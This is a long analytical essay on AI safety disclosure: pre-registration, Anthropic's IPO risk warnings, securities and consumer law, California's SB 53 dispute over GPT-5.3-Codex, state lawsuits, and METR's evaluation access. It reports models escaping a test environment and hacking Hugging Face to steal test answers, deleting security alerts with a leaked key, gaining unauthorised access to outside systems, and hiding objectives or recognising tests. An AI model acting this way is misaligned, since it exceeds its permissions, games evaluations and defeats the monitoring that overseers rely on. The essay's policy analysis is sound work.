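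Cheating on registration is a more serious problem for AI than for medicine. A drug company can't easily run a secret trial on several hundred patients, then register it as if it were new, because doctors, hospitals and patients would know. An AI developer can run 500 prompts in an afternoon, look at the score and then file a plan with a threshold just above it, so the filing date would not prove that the plan came before the test. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep some test sets under controlled access. Developers could not run those prompts before filing, but this would cover only part of what they test.

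*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a public registry for researchers. The author ends up doubtful, worrying that writing up failed experiments would take too much work, that too few people would take part, and that registering a project and then withholding it might hint at a dangerous result. The extra work matters less for a company that already writes a 300-page system card. Disclosure is a real danger in biology, where a detailed protocol might help an attacker.

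In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of disclosure for papers at a leading AI conference. Researchers would publish their test materials if this was safe, and otherwise show them to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If that was also too risky, they could describe the work but not use it to claim that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release. The proposal doesn't cover company system cards unless their claims appear in a conference paper, but a regulator or a large customer could apply the same principle to them.

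Confidential review of safety results would help the reviewers more than the public. The FDA's staff knew about the failed antidepressant trials when they approved the drugs. Turner and coauthors got the files on eight of the 12 drugs only because colleagues had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and until then doctors had to rely mostly on the journals. A developer that files its detailed results privately would therefore still need to publish the list of tests and whether the model passed each one.

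## Anthropic's share sale and the rules for company figures

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, a long account of its business, finances and risks, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes the document, so investors can read what the regulator reads, whereas doctors could not read the FDA's files on antidepressants.

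The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a registration statement, and the opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) include the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". US law relies instead on the threat of lawsuits. If a registration statement contains a serious error, people who bought the shares can recover their losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful.

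This strict liability was new for Anthropic. The general ban on securities fraud covered its earlier sales to private investors, but anyone suing under that ban must show that the company knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic used 93 of its filing's 335 pages for risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The most quoted warning in Anthropic's filing is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence is more guarded. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards (reproduced in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*).

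*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls the filing "unusually candid", whereas *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". They are probably judging it by different standards. The filing's warning of human extinction is extraordinary for a prospectus, but it gives no probability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

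Anthropic's warnings about testing matter more for interpreting a system card. In a draft of its IPO filing that Reuters saw in September, the company wrote that models' awareness of tests creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). In the public version, Nolan reports, it warned that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives.

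The launch posts are more reassuring than the prospectus, in which Anthropic warns that its safeguards might fail and damage the business. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as a powerful model "made safe for general use" and rated its misaligned behaviour as low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), posted ten days before the listing, says strong safeguards are why the company can offer Fable to everybody.

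Both accounts can be true, since a safeguard may work well today and still fail later. Anthropic also warned in its June post that the model could cause serious damage without its safeguards. Investors learned little about testing that the public could not have found elsewhere. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In its assessment of the hacking incidents, it says that reliably finding the most concerning behaviour before release "remains challenging". People who read only launch posts are much more likely to miss these admissions than people who read the long reports, whether or not they own shares.

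Anthropic's incentives also differ between the two kinds of document. A launch post has to attract customers, while a warning in a prospectus protects the company, because investors can't easily claim later that they weren't told. The length of the risk section is therefore weak evidence of candour. Mills counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 50,400 in Quantinuum's, although Quantinuum is a quantum-computing company that isn't expected to cause a global catastrophe.

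A company's disclosures can also be used against it. Anthropic complains in the filing that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than "less transparent competitors" receive. In November, campaign groups suing five AI companies under California's consumer law quoted Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The quotation appears in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*.

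The September draft did not say how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Securities law mostly requires companies to disclose what could hurt investors. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everybody else.

### False statements, half-truths and praise

The invented developer from the first section could mislead investors in several ways, and US courts would treat them differently.

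| Statement to investors | Kind of statement | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Only 0.2% of responses were harmful" (the test found 2.0%) | Misstatement | Unlawful if material |
| "Cuts harmful responses by half", without the better result of the model now on sale | Misleading omission | Unlawful if material |
| "We take safety extremely seriously" | Vague praise | Courts ignore it |
| "Our next model will fail less often" | Forecast | Often protected, but not in a first share sale |

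A fact is material if a reasonable investor would very probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect, so a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company could be material. Many safety results would not be material. For example, Mythos 5's weaker responses in long conversations about self-harm matter a great deal to a user in distress but might not affect the share price.

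In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a company does not break the main anti-fraud rule by staying completely silent, but does by telling a half-truth. The court compared a child who says nothing about having eaten a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. A developer that publishes no safety results may therefore run less legal risk than one that publishes only the good ones. The rules for registration statements are stricter, because a company also breaks the law by leaving out something the SEC requires it to include.

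A risk warning can mislead investors by leaving out a problem the company already knows about. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for leaving its general warnings about security flaws unchanged after staff had found a flaw that exposed users' data. Anthropic therefore had a good legal reason to tell investors that four of its models had already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, instead of warning only that this might happen.

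Courts ignore vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In 2009 an appeals court dismissed claims by JPMorgan Chase shareholders based on the bank's praise of its own integrity and risk management. Courts can treat detailed safety claims differently. Massey Energy, a coal company, had boasted to investors about its low injury rate before an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Investors sued, alleging that the rate was false. A judge refused to dismiss the suit on the grounds of puffery, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million.

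A claim that a model's risk is "low" is harder to classify because it is an opinion. An honest opinion is not unlawful merely because it turns out to be wrong, but the Supreme Court decided in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that called a model's risk low without having tested the model could mislead in a similar way.

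Since 1995, US federal law has protected companies' forecasts from many private lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove the company knew they were false. This protection excludes first share sales, so it did not cover Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic could rely only on an older court doctrine under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading, which gave it another reason to include so many warnings. As a listed company, it can now claim the statutory protection for later forecasts. Neither protection covers statements about how a model performed in a test, because they are not forecasts.

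### When a system card becomes a statement to investors

The anti-fraud rule can apply to documents that are not addressed to investors. In a 1998 case about advertisements that the drug company Carter-Wallace had placed in medical journals, an appeals court held that technical advertisements could support a fraud claim if market professionals used them to value the company's shares. The investors lost because they could not show that the company had known the drug was dangerous when it ran the advertisements. By the same reasoning, a false result in a system card could support a claim if analysts relied on it.

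Anthropic could launch Fable 5.2 during its share sale because SEC rules let a company continue its ordinary factual communications with customers while it sells shares. After the listing, an investor who sued over a launch post would have to prove that the company knew the post was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the investor lost money on the shares. A copying mistake like the wrong label on OpenAI's deception slide would rarely meet that test. Users who own no shares can't sue under these rules and have to rely on consumer protection law.

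### How finance deals with flattering figures

Companies often publish their own versions of profit, usually by leaving out some costs. Mowshowitz cites an "adjusted operating margin" of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter, on revenue of $16.8 billion. That is an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, but the percentage alone doesn't show which costs the company left out.

Regulation G, an SEC rule in force since 2003, deals with this directly. A listed company that publishes an adjusted figure, even in a press release, must also give the closest standard figure and a reconciliation, which lists every difference between the two. In documents filed with the SEC, the standard figure must be at least as prominent. Here is a reconciliation for an invented company, with revenue of $1,000 million, that also advertises a margin of 11%:

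| Item | $ million | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss under standard accounting rules | −40 | −4% |
| Add back: pay in the form of shares | +120 | +12% |
| Add back: legal settlement | +30 | +3% |
| Adjusted operating profit | 110 | 11% |

A reader who accepts that the settlement was a one-off but counts shares given to staff as a real cost can subtract the $120 million again and get a loss of $10 million. The company may still advertise its 11%, but Regulation G gives readers the information they need to dispute that figure.

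Investment advisers face stricter rules when they advertise past returns. If they show returns before fees, they must show returns after fees at least as prominently. For most portfolios, they must also give results for one, five and ten years, so they can't show only their best period. A similar rule would have stopped the invented developer from comparing its new model only with last year's. Advisers must also have a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate their factual claims if the SEC asks.

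Other rules hold named people responsible for the figures. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify every quarterly and annual report. Wilfully certifying a false one carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. An outside accounting firm must also audit the annual accounts and sign an opinion on them, but the opinion doesn't cover adjusted figures or risk warnings.

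None of these rules automatically applies to a failure rate in a system card. Regulation G covers only financial measures. The nearest equivalent is SEC guidance from 2020 on other figures that managers use to describe a business, such as the number of users. Under that guidance, a company that reports such a figure should define it, explain the calculation, and disclose any important change of method. If Anthropic put a safety score in its annual report as a measure of performance, this guidance would be the natural starting point for deciding what to disclose about it.

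### Whether the rules changed reporting

Audited accounts have not kept company charts honest. In 1992 the accounting researchers Vivien Beattie and Michael Jones published a study of graphs in the annual reports of 240 large British companies. They measured distortion with an index that is closely related to Tufte's lie factor:

distortion = (change shown in the graph ÷ change in the data − 1) × 100%

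An accurate graph scores zero. OpenAI's coding chart, with a lie factor of about 17, would score roughly 1,600%. Beattie and Jones treated anything beyond 5% as material. About 30% of the graphs of key financial figures exceeded that limit, and the distortions tended to flatter the company. Companies were also more likely to graph a result when it was good, which would not be visible from checking each graph individually. Beattie and Jones concluded from a later experiment that distortions above 10% could change readers' impressions.

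Auditors had checked the accounts in those reports, but their opinions did not cover the graphs. Similarly, at OpenAI's launch, Altman described the system card as accurate, but two of the slides were wrong.

Research suggests that Regulation G helped a little. Heflin and Hsu (2008) found that companies excluded somewhat fewer costs from their adjusted profits after the rule took effect, and that those profits less often met or beat analysts' forecasts. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) found that the costs companies still excluded were less likely to recur, so leaving them out was easier to justify. But some companies seemed to respond by moving ordinary expenses into "special items", which investors more readily accept as one-offs. Both studies compare reporting before and after the SEC acted. Accounting scandals and other new laws were also making companies cautious at the time, so the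 studies can't isolate the effect of the rule. Most large American companies now publish adjusted profits.

Developers might respond similarly to a rule on safety figures. If they had to explain every excluded failure, they would probably exclude fewer, but they might also classify more failures as "grader errors".

### Companies that exaggerated their AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over false claims about AI, against two investment advisers. Delphia had falsely told clients and the SEC that it used clients' personal data in machine-learning models to choose investments. According to the SEC, Delphia admitted to the agency's examiners in 2021 that it had not done this, but continued to make such claims until 2023. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not substantiate the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions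 $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

In January 2025 the SEC brought a case over a claim more like the figures in system cards. Presto Automation, a listed company, had said that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help. It imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

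All three companies exaggerated what their technology did, and investigators could check the claims against facts, such as whether Delphia had used its clients' data and how many orders Presto's staff had handled. An investigator who wanted to show that a claim of "low" risk was false would first have to establish what counts as low.

### A reconciliation for safety figures

The safety equivalent of Regulation G would require a developer to print a common test beside its own measure and explain the difference. Suppose the invented developer had to reconcile its 2.0% failure rate with a common test that uses long conversations and a model without added safeguards:

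| Version of the test | Failure rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Company's measure: single messages in its own app, graded by a model | 2.0% | – |
| The same responses, including failures the grader missed | 3.2% | +1.2 |
| The same prompts, without the app's safeguards | 7.0% | +3.8 |
| Common test: long conversations, without the app's safeguards | 15.0% | +8.0 |

This would be far more informative than "twice as safe", but it is not a reconciliation in the accountant's sense, for two reasons. First, the size of each step depends on the order of the changes, while the $120 million of share pay is the same amount whichever line the accountant adds first. If the developer had introduced long conversations before removing the safeguards, the rate might have risen from 3.2% to 5.0% and then to 15.0%, so removing the safeguards would account for 10.0 points instead of 3.8. Second, each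 step is a new experiment with its own sampling error, whereas both profit figures come from the same books.

The more serious difficulty is choosing the common test. American companies calculate standard profit under rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, but no body has comparable authority over AI safety, and developers measure different things. In its September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on the company's own audit of misaligned behaviour, but was its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark that tests resistance to hidden instructions. One result can't be calculated from the other, because a model can resist attackers well and still mislead its users.

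Without an agreed measure, a developer can also decide how much a result counts after seeing it. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained to comply with any request scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds. The company classed the result as inconclusive because models had reached the top of the test's scale and the targets were simulated people. Those reasons are sensible, but a company can't set aside a disappointing profit by calling the accounting standard inconclusive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's judgements about its risk thresholds "a function of vibes". He thinks most of them are right, but wants to know what higher number would have changed the decision on biology.

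A fixed common test would also need replacing eventually. Developers could train their models on its questions, and a test that every model passes no longer distinguishes between them. Accounting standards change too, but slowly enough for investors to compare one year's figures with the next.

Several of finance's rules would work for safety results even without a common measure. A developer could give the old and new failure rates beside every relative reduction, compare each model with the one it replaces, and explain any change of method. A named executive could certify that the launch slides match the system card. Accounting history also suggests that lawmakers need not wait for perfect standards before requiring disclosure. Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, when American companies still had wide freedom in calculating profit, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board began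 work forty years later.

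## GPT-5.3-Codex and the laws against misleading safety statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, before there were common standards. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks of their own design and follow them. Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

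The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, the level for models that could remove the bottlenecks that keep hackers from working on a large scale. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but couldn't rule it out, so it assumed that the model had reached the High level. The model was the first to reach the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one of them, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor.

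According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that it did not need the safeguards because the model could not operate independently for long periods.

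### What the framework required

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets out its rules in a table. The dispute is about how to read one row:

| Column | Entry for High cybersecurity ability |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking |
| Risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks |
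| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |

Internal deployment means use by OpenAI's own staff, so the requirement does not depend on a public release.

OpenAI argues that the condition about autonomy applies to the safeguards as well as the risk. In the system card, it calls the wording "ambiguous" and says it had only recently realised this. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the table, since there is little point in guarding against a risk that can't yet arise. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it identifies the plausible routes to harm and then chooses safeguards for each. It also calls the entries in the safeguards column "guidelines".

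But the wording supports the critics. The autonomy condition appears only in the description of the risk. The safeguards column states its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", and autonomy isn't among them. Another table in the framework already covers autonomous models and proposes a report on misalignment safeguards if such a model is High in any category, so the cybersecurity requirement would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models. This second argument is not decisive, though, because that table lists only potential responses.

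Ten months before the dispute, Zach Stein-Perlman summarised the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that a High rating for cybersecurity triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but added "probably". The critics' reading therefore seems more natural, though at least one careful reader had some doubt about it even before the dispute.

Autonomy is relevant under either reading, so the disagreement over wording matters less than it seems. The framework lists five arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, and one is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by proving this. The readings differ mainly when the evidence about autonomy is inconclusive, in which case the critics would require safeguards and OpenAI wouldn't.

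The evidence was inconclusive. OpenAI admits that it lacked "robust evaluations" of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement. Some results in the system card support the company. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Other results count against the company. OpenAI says the simulated attacks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work. In one scenario, the model found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts its attack had set off, and finished the task. It was following instructions to evade the defences, but the risk column describes much the same skill.

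OpenAI could not rule out that the model was a High hacking risk, so it added safeguards against misuse. It also could not rule out long-range autonomy, but for that risk it relied on having no evidence of the capability. It monitored its staff's use of the model only by reviewing sessions afterwards, and it says in the card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report. On the critics' reading, OpenAI probably broke its own framework.

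### SB 53's rules on statements

Under SB 53, failing to follow a framework and making misleading statements about it are separate violations. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its published framework. The same section bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

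The ban on misleading statements exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement has to meet both conditions, so an honest but careless one is not exempt. If OpenAI honestly misread its own table, that might excuse how it described its safeguards, but the section has no similar exception for failing to put them in place.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, points to a possibly misleading statement. OpenAI says in the system card's introduction that it is "activating the associated safeguards", and explains only much later why it left some out. Someone who read only the introduction would probably assume that OpenAI had met every requirement in the row. But OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the same document, which is good evidence that it was not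 trying to hide anything.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it, according to the legislation site PolicyRisk. Smaller frontier developers must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk either, but the penalties in section 22757.15 of the same code (2025) apply to large ones. Large developers have annual revenue of at least $500 million, so one violation would cost the smallest of them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it by adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

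Developers can also reduce the number of promises that the law makes binding. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI designates the document as its framework under SB 53 and leaves out the disputed requirement. The document's top level for hacking ability repeats the definition of Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, almost word for word, but omits the instruction to "halt further development". Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had likewise written a separate compliance document and said that its fuller policy would remain voluntary.

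If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that the law requires it to follow a different framework, not the Preparedness Framework. The ban on misleading statements would be harder to avoid, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned false or misleading statements only if the developer made them knowingly. Later amendments brought the act much closer to SB 53. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and $3 million for later ones. From 2028, Illinois will require an outsider to check the published results, which neither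 New York nor California requires.

### What California has done since

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

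In July, two other OpenAI models did what the risk column had described. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test environment, reached the internet, and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. They reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked, "where are the safeguards now?", recalling OpenAI's argument in February that the safeguards applied only to autonomous models.

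The hack shows that OpenAI had at most five months to prepare before its models could bypass its technical restrictions, and that waiting for clear evidence of autonomy was risky. It doesn't prove that the critics were right about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it involved newer models.

It also started an argument about whether the models had reached Critical. Several experts told Nolan that they seemed to have. Johnston agreed but accepted some doubt, because the definition requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, saying it was conducting a review. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and that the company paused some internal work on it.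 OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing.

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls the company a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive, Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. Bonta blames the Hugging Face hack on a lack of safeguards, according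 to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A court could therefore decide the case without ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex or the disputed row.

### Consumer law and evidence in advance

American consumer law banned deceptive claims about products, including claims about safety, long before SB 53. Under the test the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the claim. It judges the overall impression, so a misleading headline is usually still deceptive even if a footnote gives accurate information. The states have their own consumer laws, many with similar tests.

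The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a company advertises that "tests show" something, it must already have those tests. For other claims, the evidence needed depends on the product, the cost of obtaining evidence and the harm a false claim could do. A company that guesses can break the rule even if the guess turns out to be right. By this standard, the hypothetical developer's 500 prompts would not be enough to support the claim "twice as safe".

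The closest precedent for legal action over a safety figure in a system card is a settlement that the attorney general of Texas announced in September 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the advertised error rates were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

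To support such a low rate under the 3/*n* rule, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe error, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The rate also depends on which errors the company counts as severe, so another company could report a very different rate for the same summaries.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain what any such figure in its advertising means and how the company calculated it, or to have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the advertised rate was false. Under similar terms, OpenAI would probably have had to say who or what graded the production traffic behind its mental health figures.

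Consumer law covers many more subjects than SB 53, as a comparison with some earlier examples shows:

| Safety claim | SB 53's ban on misleading statements | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's deception rate, wrongly labelled 50.0% | Does not apply, because the claim is not about catastrophic risk | Applies, but the error made the product look worse |
| Mental health failures down "65-80%" | Does not apply, for the same reason | Applies if the headline misleads customers |
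| o3 below the High level for biology | Would apply now, but the claim came before the law | Applies only if it affects customers' choices |
| Alignment risk from Mythos 5 "very low" | Applies, with the good-faith exception | Applies only if it affects customers' choices |

SB 53's ban therefore doesn't cover many of the claims that matter most to ordinary users. A company's claim about biological weapons, on the other hand, may matter a great deal to the public but not affect whether anybody subscribes to its chatbot.

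### The state lawsuits and federal subpoenas

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI under consumer law. The state accuses the company and Sam Altman of "falsely assuring users" that ChatGPT was safe while suppressing internal warnings, and of playing down the chatbot's dangerous errors (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Florida wants damages and an end to the alleged deception.

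Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They also allege that the chatbot coached people to kill themselves and that the company created models that hacked other businesses.

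OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said its continuing review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. Levy (2026) adds in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that, according to OpenAI, outside experts review its policies and its models' behaviour. OpenAI wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

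The allegations remain unproven. Those about false assurances may be harder to prove than an allegation about a wrong error rate, because "safe" and "adequate" have no agreed measure. The states would have to identify what OpenAI told customers, show how a reasonable person would have understood it, and show that the product or the testing fell short. OpenAI can point to the risks and failures it describes in its system cards. But most ChatGPT users have never opened one, and the states can cite the same cards as evidence that the company knew about the problems.

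Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Later improvements would not make an earlier false claim true, but they could affect what a court orders the company to change. The campaign group Common Sense Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended.

The federal inquiry is at an earlier stage. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena demands evidence without alleging that any particular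 statement was false. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models.

### Does liability reward silence?

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since what they say could get them into trouble.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports the objection. OpenAI was unsure whether the model was High and chose the more cautious rating. If it had placed the model just below High, the Midas Project could not have cited the missing safeguards in its accusation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, describes a similar problem in a passage Gallagher quotes. He says the framework's thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't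 think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

The objection is met in SB 53 because the law also requires companies to publish, so a developer that says nothing breaks it too. By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can do this in a system card. Had SB 53 applied in March 2025, Google would have had to publish a report by the day it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless it could show that an "experimental" release was not a deployment.

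The duty also applies when a developer has "substantially modified" an existing model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what qualifies. Gallagher reports a case from February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so that model's safety tests applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If she is right, the public used the new model for seven days without a report on it.

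SB 53 requires companies to publish assessments only of catastrophic risk, so the objection is stronger for other subjects. OpenAI published its figures on mental health conversations without any such duty, and lawyers suing the company can now use them. A rival that has never measured the problem has no such figures that could be used against it. Consumer law bars that rival from advertising its chatbot as safe without evidence, but it doesn't generally require the rival to run the tests. A compulsory version of the regular report that Steven Adler proposed would remove the advantage of not measuring the problem.

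The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Going by the list in Mayer Brown (2025), a model that escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone would usually count as a critical safety incident only if it deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The largest gap concerns the use of models inside the company, which was the subject of the February dispute. According to the California Assembly's analysis, late amendments removed assessments of the risk from internal use from the information developers must publish. Instead, large developers send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The public learned that OpenAI's internal monitoring was too weak for a formal safeguards report because OpenAI said so in its system card. A company that wanted to avoid a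 similar accusation could send the details only to the state.

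## METR at Anthropic and what external verification requires

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let outsiders study the models it uses internally and publish their conclusions. California, by contrast, accepts confidential summaries about such models. Six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluation organisation, received company computers and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This is a form of external verification, in which people who do not work for the developer check a safety claim and can reach their own conclusion.

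In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that publishing some safety information would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and then publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

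Anthropic has compared METR's team with the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners can legally order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't remove them. But American examiners keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so METR's readers may learn more than a bank's customers do. Even access and legal authority don't guarantee success. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023.

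### What METR has published since

METR has published three documents about Anthropic since the announcement, all from work that began before it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review based only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

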